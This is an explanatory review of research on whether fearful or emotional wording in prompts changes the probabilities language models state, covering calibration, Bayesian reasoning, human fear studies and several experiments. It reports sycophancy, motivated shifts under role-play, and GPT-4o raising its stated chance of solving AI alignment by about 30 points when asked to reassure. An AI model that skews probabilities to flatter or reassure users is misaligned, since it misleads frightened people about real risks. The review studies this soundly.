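# Do alarmed framings shift the probabilities language models state?

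## Stated probabilities, calibration, and the difference between tone and evidence

Large language models, which run chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When asked how likely something is, a model usually gives a number, and people now ask for such numbers about their health, their savings and the fate of the world. Many are frightened when they ask, or use words that assume the worst. If the wording alone raises the number, a frightened person has another reason to panic, and if it lowers the number, someone who should call a doctor may not.

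Suppose a parent tells a model the age, temperature and symptoms of their four-year-old, who has had a fever since yesterday, and asks for the probability that this is an emergency. In a second version of the message, the parent gives the same details but adds that they are shaking with fear and need an answer this second. Suppose also that, over many repetitions, the model writes 1% in reply to the calm message and 5% in reply to the panicked one. The stated probability has shifted although nothing about the child has changed. It is harder to tell whether the shift is a mistake, because a parent's panic can be evidence about the child's condition.

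A *framing* here is a change of wording or tone that adds no information about the event in question. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of differently worded questions, similarly defines a framing effect as a change in a model's response when the phrasing changes but the evidence stays the same. An *alarmed framing* expresses fear or panic, or dwells on the worst outcome.

### Getting a number out of a model

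The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, and the number it writes is its *stated probability*. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 ways of asking for forecasts. In their plainest prompt, they asked for an estimate between 0% and 100% in the form "Forecast: X%".

Another method looks at the computation just before the number appears. Models produce text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single digits, and at every step they compute a probability for each token that could come next. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this to measure a model's confidence in its own answers. The procedure stops the output just after "0." and takes the probabilities P(d) of the ten digits d that could follow.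 Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so that a 2 stands for 0.25 and a 3 for 0.35, and the confidence is the weighted average:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

A model that puts 70% on the digit 2 and 30% on the digit 3 gets an average of 0.28. This average reflects how the model divides its probability between the digits, which a single written digit would not show. It cannot fall below 0.05 or rise above 0.95, which is a limitation for questions about rare disasters.

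Text placed before an answer can change the answer's token probabilities even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score of those answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. An outburst of fear is also text before the answer, so measuring token probabilities instead of the written number does not avoid the effects of framing. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities anyway, and users see only the written number.

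Researchers need more than one run, whichever number they collect. Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can yield 1% on one run and 3% on the next. If a researcher asks once calmly and once in panic, any difference between the two answers could be due to chance rather than tone. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran one forecasting system five times on the same questions, and its answers to a question had a standard deviation of about four percentage points. With that much noise, two single answers to the same prompt will typically differ by several points. Averaging helps a good deal. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) puts the reliability of one run at 0.54 and that of the mean of five at 0.85, where 1 would mean no run-to-run noise.

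Some researchers, including Schoenegger and colleagues, set the randomness to zero instead. This makes the result repeatable, but the single remaining reply is roughly the most likely one, so the method would miss a framing that made higher numbers more probable without making any one of them the most likely. A quicker method is to ask the model how often it would say "yes" if asked ten times. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried this in *BASIL* and found that the resulting numbers were much less consistent with the models' other stated probabilities than directly requested numbers were.

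The stated probability also depends on *post-training*, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and ratings of answers. To isolate this effect, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked eleven raw models and their chat versions the same questions in *OptimismBench*.

### Judging the number

It is hard to tell from one question whether a model's stated probability was wrong. If a model gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, 20% may still have been the right answer. We therefore have to compare its probabilities with outcomes over many questions. A model has good *calibration* when events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, if it gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about 10 should happen. If 20 of them happen, the model's 20% is too low.

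Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can be perfectly calibrated without showing which of its answers to trust, if it reports its overall rate of correct answers as its confidence in every answer. The equivalent for events is to give only the *base rate*, meaning how often events of this kind happen in general. If 1 feverish child in 100 has an emergency, then answering "1%" for every child is calibrated but doesn't help identify the child who has one. The base rate is still a good starting point. One of the prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested asks for the historical frequency of similar events and then for an adjustment to the case at hand.

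Good overall calibration can also hide errors related to the user's tone. A model might answer 20% to 100 questions, half from calm users and half from frightened ones. If 15 of the calm users' events happen and 5 of the frightened users' events do, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its answers were ten percentage points too low for the calm users and ten too high for the frightened ones. Matta and colleagues make the general point that good calibration over a whole set of questions does not guarantee good calibration on any part of it.

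They also show that a stated confidence can be stable without being informative. In their main experiment, on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, written confidences hardly moved when the researchers paraphrased a question. But nearly all of those confidences were close to certainty, whether the answers were right or wrong. A confidence that is stuck at one level won't change with tone or anything else.

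Researchers mostly score individual forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The four models from 2024 in the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues did slightly better, scoring between 0.208 and 0.227.

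The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. The algebra is short. If the forecaster's true estimate is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. A forecaster who believes 20% but says 40% to be on the safe side adds 0.04 to their expected score. For rare events the penalty is tiny, and saying 5% instead of 1% adds only 0.0016. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that alarm has not inflated small risks.

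Percentage points are also a poor measure in such cases. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first makes the event five times as likely. *Log-odds*, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, correct for this. They are 0 for 50%, −2.94 for 5% and −4.60 for 1%. On this scale, a given piece of evidence moves every probability by the same amount. The *framing gap* is the difference in log-odds between a model's answers to an alarmed and a calm version of the same question. It is 1.65 for the feverish child and would be 0.16 for a rise from 50% to 54%.

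### When alarm is evidence

*Evidence* is information that is more or less probable if the event will happen than if it will not. A gap of 1.65 is a mistake if parents panic just as often when their child is safe as when the child is in danger, because panic is then only framing and should not change the forecast. If parents panic more often when their child is in danger, panic is evidence, and a good forecaster should use it.

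Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in light of new information, gives how much a panicked message should raise the probability of a real emergency. Suppose that 1 message in 100 concerns a real emergency, and that parents panic in 60% of real emergencies and 20% of other cases. Of 10,000 messages, 100 concern real emergencies, and 60 of these are panicked. Of the other 9,900, 1,980 are panicked. A panicked message therefore concerns a real emergency in 60 cases out of 2,040, or about 2.9%. Because panic is three times as common in real emergencies, multiplying the original odds of 1:99 by three gives the same result, 3:99.

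A model that goes from 1% to 2.9% after reading the panicked wording has therefore updated correctly, but the model that went to 5% has overshot. The panic justified an increase of ln 3, or 1.10, in log-odds. That model's increase was 1.65, so 0.55 of it was unjustified.

The factor of three is invented, but such factors have been measured. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (2020), Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues had callers to a Copenhagen medical helpline rate their worry from 1 to 5 before they spoke to anyone. Of 11,338 callers, 5.1% were admitted to hospital within 48 hours. Of the 1,500 who reported maximum worry, 170 (11.3%) were admitted. Maximum worry was therefore about 2.4 times as common among the callers who were later admitted as among the rest.

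*How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* (Gren, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) used the calls about ill children from the same data. These callers closely resemble the imaginary parent. Of 2,857 children, 1.9% had a hospital stay of at least 24 hours. The share was 3.2% (24 of 751) among children of highly worried parents and about 1% (9 of 931) among children of parents with little worry. Worry was informative, but about 97% of the highly worried parents had a child who needed no such stay. Calm was informative too, so a calm message is not automatically a neutral baseline.

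These figures have limitations. Two thirds of the helpline's callers declined to take part, and doctors may be readier to admit patients who are visibly worried. Worry also overlaps with facts that a caller would report anyway. Callers with maximum worry had 6.1 times the odds of admission of those with minimal worry, but the figure fell to 3.1 after Gamst-Jensen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, the reason for the call and who was calling. Likewise, the more of the relevant facts a prompt already contains, the less its tone can add. The proper test is whether, among messages that report the same facts, alarm is more common in real emergencies.

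For many questions, a user's alarm is no evidence about the answer. A nervous flyer's fear is unrelated to the state of the engines, and a person who lies awake over nuclear war has no private information about it. In such cases, any change in the model's stated probability in response to an alarmed tone is an error.

Psychologists have had a version of this argument about people. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that two descriptions ought to produce the same judgement only if they are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. The traditional view required only logical equivalence. Their reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team. People are more likely to mention a team's success rate if the team generally impresses them than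 if they think it incompetent, even when the record is the same. A listener who hears about successes rather than failures can therefore infer that the speaker probably thinks well of the team.

The objection has some force against experiments on language models. When an experimenter adds panic to prompts at will, panic is unrelated to the truth within the experiment. But the model receives only one message, which doesn't show that the panic was added, and panic and danger may well have occurred together in its training text. A modest upward shift when a user describes frightening symptoms is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A shift much larger than real callers' worry justifies is stronger evidence, as is any shift on a question about which the user could have no special knowledge.

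Atwell and colleagues faced the same difficulty with opinions. A user's belief that something will happen may be evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily showing *sycophancy*, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to believe or want. They therefore attributed the same opinion to a named third person and counted as sycophantic only the extra movement when the opinion was the user's own. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the movement (0.32 of 0.40 in log-odds) also occurred when the opinion was the third person's. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the third person's opinion moved the answer slightly away from that opinion, and attributing it to the user instead moved the answer 0.62 towards it. A test of alarm could similarly attribute the alarm to a third person, such as a frightened neighbour. The method is imperfect because users often know more about their own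 affairs than a third person does.

Evidence can also be mistaken for framing. Cho and Koshiyama add single sentences to their scenarios, for instance that the founder of a company has ten years of experience in the industry or has never run a startup, and they discuss the resulting swings of 20 to 26 percentage points as an effect of framing. But a founder's experience is evidence about whether the company will succeed, so a good forecaster would change their estimate after reading such a sentence.

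### Expressed fear, emotional roles and disaster wording

The phrase "alarmed framing" covers at least three different manipulations, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

In the case of the feverish child, the user expresses fear. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of prompt by adding a sentence of urgency and anxiety to medical exam questions. They also did the reverse, rewriting real patients' messages as neutral clinical descriptions. Tone is hardest to separate from evidence when the user expresses fear, because the frightened person may have seen the patient.

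An experimenter can also assign the model an emotion as part of a role. A prompt in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tells the model to imagine being a person who has just been through some event and felt a particular emotion, and to answer as that person. The assigned emotion is not evidence about the world. But if the model states a higher probability when playing a terrified person, that is not clearly an error, because it was asked for that person's answer, not its own best estimate.

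Finally, a question can be alarming because of the outcome it names, even if its wording expresses no feeling. Cho and Koshiyama ask for the probability that a student passes an exam and, separately, the probability that the student does not pass. The two answers should add up to 100%, so a researcher has to subtract one of them from 100% before comparing. A model that gives 70% to passing should give 30% to not passing. If it gives 40% instead, that implies a 60% chance of passing, ten points lower than its first answer.

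Ordinary messages express fear and name the feared outcome together. When a user types "am I going to die?", we cannot attribute a shift in the answer to either one alone.

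## Why alarm might move the number: human findings and four mechanisms

Language models learn from text that people wrote, some of it while they were afraid. If frightened people overstate the chance of harm, a model could learn to do the same. Experiments suggest that fear raises people's estimates of risk on average, but the effect is small and varies a lot between studies. One of the best-known findings has only partly replicated.

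### How fear changes people's own estimates

Lerner and Keltner (2001) found in *Fear, anger, and risk* that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones that resembled those of happy people. The pattern appeared both in people prone to an emotion and in people in whom the researchers had induced it. Psychologists had previously expected any unpleasant emotion to make people more pessimistic. Lerner and Keltner argued that fear and anger differ because fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and little control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and people carry that outlook into their judgements of other things.

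Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans, who judged how their chances of various life events compared with other people's. The predicted pattern appeared overall and for positive events, but not for negative events, which are what frightened users ask about. Lu and colleagues also point out that some of the original comparisons had p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold even with more lenient one-tailed tests. They left out the fourth study, which induced emotions, so their results concern only people's general tendency to feel fear or anger.

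A national experiment after the attacks of September 11, 2001 comes closer to what people ask of language models, because its participants gave percentages. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) surveyed 973 Americans and found that fear increased estimates of risk and anger reduced them. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to write about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the attacks, and then presented a picture and an audio clip chosen to strengthen that emotion. Participants then gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, of eight events in the next twelve months. Five concerned terrorism, and the others were catching the flu, being the victim of a violent crime other than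 terrorism, and dying from any cause.

The result may not be a pure effect of fear, for three reasons. The experiment had no neutral group, so we can't tell how far fear alone moved people from a calm estimate. The clip shown to the fear group was about the threat of anthrax and bioterrorism, so it gave people evidence of the danger as well as frightening them. And three of the five terrorism questions were about participants' own reactions: trouble sleeping, travelling less and screening their mail. People who have just become more afraid may be right to expect more of these reactions.

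The percentages were also inconsistent. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), participants put the chance of being directly affected by an attack at 20% for themselves and 48% for the average American. In a nationally representative sample, the two averages cannot both be right, because the average American's risk is the average of everyone's individual risk. People evidently use percentages loosely when asked about such risks, and a model that learns from their writing may do the same.

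*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with higher risk estimates and more cautious choices, with an average correlation of 0.22. For the 43 results on estimates of likelihood, the average correlation was 0.17. In an experiment with two equal groups, that corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. For example, if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the frightened group's estimates would be about 7 points higher on average.

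The individual correlations behind this average ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and studies that frightened people more did not reliably find larger effects. In Lerner and Keltner's theory, anger lowers estimates of risk, so the effect of fear should look largest in studies that compare frightened people with angry ones. Those studies instead found an average correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.25 in studies with a neutral comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance.

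The newest large experiment found no effect. Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, showed film clips to participants in a study of 7,000 people and then measured how much risk they took when their choices affected their pay. A separate group's ratings confirmed that the clips produced the intended emotions, but people who watched them took about as much risk as people who watched nothing. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, also doubt some of the links earlier researchers claimed between particular emotions and risk-taking. Neither result rules out an effect on stated probabilities, because people can become more pessimistic without choosing differently. But Wake and colleagues found effects of similar size for choices and for estimates, so finding no effect on choices weakens the case for an effect on estimates.

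Most of these experiments used *incidental* fear, which comes from something unrelated to the risk, such as a film clip, whereas a parent's fear about a fever comes from the fever itself. The participants were also afraid themselves. A language model reads a message from someone who is afraid, which makes it more like the nurse who takes the parent's call. Human findings about fear therefore apply most directly if the model writes as a frightened person would.

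### When the probability stops mattering

Strong emotion can also make people less sensitive to how likely a harm is, which is different from making them think the harm is more likely. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) notes that nearly all theories of choice at the time assumed people judge how desirable and how likely each outcome is, then combine the two. Under these theories, people should pay far more to avoid a 99% chance of harm than a 1% chance.

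Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. For the loss of money, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Dread of the shock made the difference between a remote chance and a near certainty matter much less. It did not raise anyone's estimate of the probability, because the researchers had told participants what the probabilities were.

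The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called this *probability neglect* in an article of the same name. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) applies the idea to terrorism, where vivid images of an attack lead people to overreact to very improbable harms. We cannot tell from such an overreaction whether people overestimate the probability or disregard it.

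A language model could show something similar in its advice. It might give a sound probability but advise every frightened parent to go to the emergency department, whether the probability was 0.1% or 20%. Alarm could also make the stated probabilities themselves less sensitive to the facts. Suppose a model asked calmly gives one child a 1% chance of an emergency and a much sicker child a 20% chance, but asked in panic, it gives both 5%. The first answer has risen by 1.65 in log-odds and the second has fallen by 1.56, so the average framing gap is close to zero. But the model no longer distinguishes between the two children, so its *evidence response* (how far its answer moves when real evidence is added, compared with how far it should move) has fallen to zero.

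### Four mechanisms in a language model

Alarm could change a model's stated probability in at least four ways, whether or not the model has anything like an emotion.

One mechanism is imitation. A base model continues a text the way similar texts in its training data continue, and panicked writing about an illness probably contains more dire predictions than calm writing does. Post-training may weaken this tendency without removing it. If a model imitates frightened text, it should state a higher probability of harm when the prompt is alarmed.

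Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested a related effect with hope instead of fear. They told ten models that a simulation had put the chance of drawing a certain ball from an urn at 50%. They also told the models to play a really hopeful character and to let emotions guide the character where appropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 3 then gave probabilities above 50% even when the character had nothing at stake. The shift appeared only with explicit instructions, since four models showed no such bias on the urn questions in an earlier experiment without them.

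The same work shows that imitating people can also lower the stated chance of a bad outcome. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a character with a strong interest in a football match, it gave a highly undesirable result a 40% chance, although the prompt had put it at 50%. People who dread an outcome sometimes convince themselves that it won't happen. Imitation should therefore raise the number only if the message sounds like someone who expects the worst. An internal representation of fear may also matter. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) added such a representation to an image-reading model's activations, which made the model label more buildings unsafe.

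Sycophancy, which Yongsatianchot and Marsella describe as producing agreeable but incorrect answers, is another possible cause. A frightened user often believes that harm is likely but wants to hear that it is not, so a sycophantic model could raise its stated probability to match the belief or lower it to reassure the user.

If the model gives users the answer they hope for, the probability it states falls. This effect is better treated separately, as reassurance. Post-training raters may prefer comforting replies when a user is distressed. GPT-4 often answers negative messages in a more positive tone than the user's, but a comforting tone does not require a lower number. A reply to a frightened parent can mention that most fevers pass on their own and still give the same probability of an emergency as a reply to a calm parent.

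Finally, a model may treat the user's tone as evidence, which Bayes' rule allows when panic is more common in real emergencies. This mechanism predicts a rise only where alarm is informative, and it predicts the size of that rise. The Copenhagen helpline figures from Gren and colleagues imply a gap of about 1.2 in log-odds between children of highly worried parents and children of parents with little worry, before adjusting for the symptoms parents reported. For a nervous flyer who asks whether the plane will crash, the gap should be zero. Inference from tone is the only one of these mechanisms that can make the stated probability systematically more accurate.

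### Telling the mechanisms apart

These effects can cancel. If agreeing with the user's fear raises the log-odds of the model's answer by 0.7 and reassuring the user lowers them by 0.7, the stated probability stays the same. A researcher might conclude that the user's fear doesn't affect the model, even though a small change in training could make one effect larger than the other.

Effects can also cancel out across questions. Suppose a model answers 5% to the calm versions of a hundred questions, then 10% to half of the alarmed versions and 2.4% to the other half. The average framing gap is about zero, although the alarmed wording has roughly doubled or halved every answer. The average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.75, which shows the effect that the average hides. But random variation between runs also produces gaps in both directions, so researchers need to compare this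 figure with the average size of the gap between two batches of answers to the same calm prompts.

Ignoring the sign does not help when two mechanisms cancel within a single answer, so researchers then need prompts that affect only some of the mechanisms. For example, fear and the belief that harm is likely usually occur together, but a parent can be terrified and still write that it is probably nothing, or can calmly expect the worst. The effect of imitating fear should depend on how afraid the parent sounds, while the effect of sycophancy should depend on what the parent says they believe. The table shows how each mechanism, acting alone, should change the stated probability of harm compared with a calm message that gives the same facts and no opinion.

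| Prompt | Imitation | Sycophancy | Reassurance | Inference from tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened parent who expects the worst | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Frightened parent who thinks it is probably nothing | Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Calm parent who expects the worst | No change | Higher | No change | No change |
| Nervous flyer who expects a crash | Higher | Higher | Lower | No change |
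| Nurse who forwards a frightened parent's message and asks for a probability | Higher | Little change | Little change | Higher |
| Calm question after an unrelated frightening story | Higher | No change | No change | No change |

No single row identifies a mechanism. When a nurse forwards the message, the model has no frightened person to agree with or comfort, so any rise that remains suggests imitation or inference. An unrelated frightening story can distinguish these two because it contains no information about the child. If the story also raises the answer, imitation contributes to the rise; if not, inference is the better explanation, especially if the rise also disappears when the prompt mentions that this parent panics over every fever.

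The calm parent who expects the worst is a harder case, because a parent's opinion can itself be evidence. Attributing the same opinion to a third person, as Atwell and colleagues did, helps separate agreement with the user from a reasonable update. The description of the illness also has to stay the same throughout, because frightened people tend to spell out what could go wrong. According to support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, such detail can raise an estimate even without emotion.

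Comparing a raw model with its chat version can also help separate imitation from reassurance, because imitation should already be present in the raw model, while reassurance probably comes mostly from post-training. If alarm raises the raw model's stated probability of harm but lowers the chat version's, post-training has probably taught the model to reassure frightened users.

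## Experiments that add emotion to the prompt and record a probability or risk rating

The simplest way to test whether alarm changes a model's stated probability is to add emotion to a prompt, keep the facts the same and compare the numbers. Few researchers have done this. Four experiments from 2025 come closest. Each adds a different element to the prompt: a user who pleads for a good forecast, a character who hopes for or dreads an outcome, a doctor with a positive or negative outlook, or an instruction to comfort the reader. None includes a user who panics about the event in question.

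### Appeals to try harder

The best data on real forecasts come from Schoenegger and colleagues, who tested 38 prompts, two of them emotional. Their Emotional Prompt adds one sentence to the plain request for a forecast: "This is very important to my career." They took the idea from earlier work on whether emotional appeals improve models' answers. The High Personal Stakes prompt describes a correct forecast as enormously important to the user and ends with "please do not let me down on this!"

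Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench under every prompt. The correct answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One question asked whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year, and another whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December.

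| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | n/a |
| Emotional Prompt | 46.1% | 13.4 points | +0.004 |
| High Personal Stakes | 45.1% | 14.2 points | +0.004 |

The two emotional sentences hardly changed the mean forecast. One raised it by 0.8 percentage points and the other lowered it by 0.2. Asking the model to start from the base rate had a larger effect, lowering the mean by 2.5 points. Across all 38 prompts, the means ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%. The emotional sentences also had little effect on how far the forecasts were from 50%.

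Both Brier scores were very slightly worse, with p-values above 0.6. Small shifts in the forecasts barely affect the Brier score, so the mean forecasts are better evidence that the appeals had little overall effect.

The emotional prompt did change individual forecasts, but probably not because of its emotion. The change in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.09 across forecasts, both for that prompt and for one that only asked the models to read the question again. Near 50%, a shift in a forecast changes its Brier score by about the same amount, so shifts of around nine percentage points up or down must have been common. Any rewording of a prompt seems to change individual answers by about this much, even with the models' randomness set to zero.

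The averages could still hide an effect of mood. If a pleading tone made a model more pessimistic, the model might give a higher probability of a bankruptcy and a lower probability of a new vaccine, leaving the mean over all questions unchanged. Checking this would require comparing questions on which "yes" is bad news with those on which it is good news. Schoenegger and colleagues were looking for prompts that improve accuracy and did not report this comparison.

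The paper's tables suggest an effect that the paper doesn't discuss. The models answered 391 of 400 questions under the control prompt, judging by the number of comparisons available for most other prompts. They declined to answer 31 of those 391 under High Personal Stakes and 17 under the Emotional Prompt. Under most other prompts, three or fewer answers were missing. A few unemotional prompts were missing about 20, so emotion is not the only possible cause, but a model told how much depends on its forecast may be more likely to decline to give one.

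The main limitation is that these prompts express pressure to perform. A user who says their career depends on a forecast hasn't said which outcome they fear or expect, so the prompt gives a sycophantic model no opinion to agree with and a reassuring model no indication of which answer would be comforting. The user's career also provides no evidence about the weather in France. Sycophancy, reassurance and inference from tone therefore all predict roughly what Schoenegger and colleagues found, and the result doesn't count against any of them.

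### Emotions assigned to a role

Yongsatianchot and Marsella gave the model a personal stake in the outcomes of scenarios about drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane approaching Florida, a football match and a match of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. Each prompt stated that simulations had put the chance of the event at 25%, 50% or 75%, so the unbiased answer was that number.

The prompts also varied how good or bad the event would be. In the worst version of the urn scenario, a contestant starts with $10,000 and loses all of it if the ball is blue. The worst version of the hurricane scenario includes the sentence "You've decided to ride out the storm in your mobile home." Some prompts gave the model no character to play, some told it to imagine being in the situation, and others told it to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional in Florida.

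Their first experiment ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 ten times on each of 360 combinations, giving 14,400 answers. Most of the results were null. Without a character to play, the models stayed at the stated chance, and no model showed a clear bias about the urn or the hurricane even when it played Taylor. The mobile home scenario comes closest to mortal danger, and it did not produce a clear shift in either direction. But the prompt describes the danger without expressing fear, and it supplies the answer as a probability the model can copy, which a parent asking about a fever usually would not do.

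The exceptions were in sports, and only when the model played Taylor. With a stated chance of 50%, DeepSeek V3 gave a quidditch team a 62.5% chance of winning on average when Taylor was its passionate supporter and 33% when Taylor supported the opponents. For football, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 66.5% and 40%. These differences are 1.22 and 1.09 in log-odds, about as large as the 1.10 update that panic justified in the invented example of the feverish child. No update was justified here, because a fan's loyalty doesn't affect the match.

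The pattern was less regular at other stated chances. At 25%, DeepSeek gave Taylor's favourite team a 40% chance and Claude gave it 38%, but only DeepSeek lowered its answer, to 16.5%, when Taylor supported the other side. At 75%, DeepSeek answered 82.5% when Taylor supported the team and 26% when Taylor supported its opponents. The 26% is strange because it is lower than the 33% DeepSeek gave when Taylor supported the opponents at a stated chance of 50%. DeepSeek may have answered about the wrong team, since the simulations gave Taylor's own team a 25% chance.

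For the experiment with a hopeful character, Yongsatianchot and Marsella reused the urn scenario, where the models had resisted the bias, and kept the stated chance at 50%. They added six models, four of which reason at length before answering, and expressed the hope in one sentence: "You feel really hopeful about the outcome."

Claude Opus 3 put the chance of a blue ball at 65.7% when blue would win Taylor a large prize, and at 35.5% when blue would make Taylor lose everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 61.5% and 38.5%. The version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering showed a much smaller difference, with 52.5% and 45%. Hope therefore raised the stated probability of a good event and lowered that of a bad one, so whether emotion raises the stated probability depends on the event.

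Yongsatianchot and Marsella did not run the same experiment with fear. If fear had the opposite effect to hope, a terrified Taylor would put the chance of losing the money above 50%. But the estimate could also fall, as it did for the football fans who dreaded a defeat. Even a large shift would not clearly be an error, because the prompt invited the model to let Taylor's emotions guide the answer.

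In *Affective-ROPTester*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used prompts that assigned an outlook to a doctor. They tested whether models could use Chinese hospital admission notes to predict retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind premature babies. The models had to reply with a single label: low-risk, medium-risk or high-risk. The correct label depended on whether the infant was later diagnosed with no disease, mild disease or severe disease. The test set contained 331 infants, divided almost equally between the three labels.

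They compared three versions of the instruction: negative, neutral and positive. The percentages of correct labels were as follows.

| Model | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 33.5% | 37.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37.8% | 40.8% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.2% | 43.5% | 49.2% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 55.0% | 53.5% |
| o3-mini | 50.8% | 54.1% | 57.1% |

All five models did worst under the negative instruction, but each labeled only 10 to 18 fewer of the 331 infants correctly than under the neutral one. The positive instruction helped LLaMA 3.3 a lot and three other models less, while o4-mini labeled five fewer infants correctly.

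The errors are more informative than the accuracy because they show whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk. Zhao and colleagues give an example from the 112 infants who did not develop the disease. The model labelled 86 of them (77%) high-risk under the negative instruction, 56 (50%) under the neutral one and 24 (21%) under the positive one. This is the largest shift towards higher risk in any of the four experiments, and it seems at first to be strong evidence that a gloomy framing makes a model overestimate risk.

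But the positive instruction conveys a claim about the base rate as well as a mood. It describes a children's eye doctor who "believes that most cases can successfully avoid retinopathy". That is roughly true of the hospital's patients, since about 70% of the infants in the full set of records did not develop the disease. However, only a third of those in the test set avoided it, because Zhao and colleagues had selected equal numbers for each label, so the claim is false there.

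The claim could cause a big change even without emotion. A forecaster who assumed that a third of the infants would avoid the disease, and then learned that the true share was 70%, should by Bayes' rule raise the log-odds of avoiding it by 1.54 for every infant. That is enough to change many of the labels. A prompt that made the same claim in a flat tone might work as well as the one with the confident doctor. Zhao and colleagues quote only the positive instruction, so it is unclear whether the negative one also makes a claim about how many infants fall ill.

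With a plain instruction, the models were heavily biased towards high risk. Qwen 2.5 correctly classified 100 of the 108 infants who developed severe disease but only 6 of the 112 who stayed healthy, and GPT-4o classified none of the healthy ones correctly. Almost any push towards low risk would make such models more accurate, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence that cheerful prompts improve their judgement. The same prompt could make a model that underestimates risk less accurate.

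A high-risk label is also an indirect measure of probability, because it depends on both the model's estimate of the infant's risk and the threshold it uses for applying the label. A doctor who dreads missing a case might flag an infant at a 10% risk, while a more relaxed colleague who agrees about the risk waits for 30%. The negative instruction may have lowered the threshold without changing the estimate. Asking for a percentage before the label would have distinguished a lower threshold from a higher estimate.

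### Requests for reassurance

The smallest of the four experiments also produced a large change in a stated percentage. *LLM Alignment Experiment* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which GPT-4o answered the question "What is the probability that AI alignment will be solved before 2040?" AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by a probability, and ended by describing the audience as a researcher or a policy-maker, with or without the addition "who you are trying to reassure". Each of the four versions ran eight times in separate conversations.

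The request to reassure raised the stated probability by nearly 30 percentage points for both audiences, and changing the audience made little difference. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the shift. If answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two averages of eight answers would have a standard error of five points, so a shift of 30 would be six standard errors. But the post does not list the individual answers, and it covers only one question and one model.

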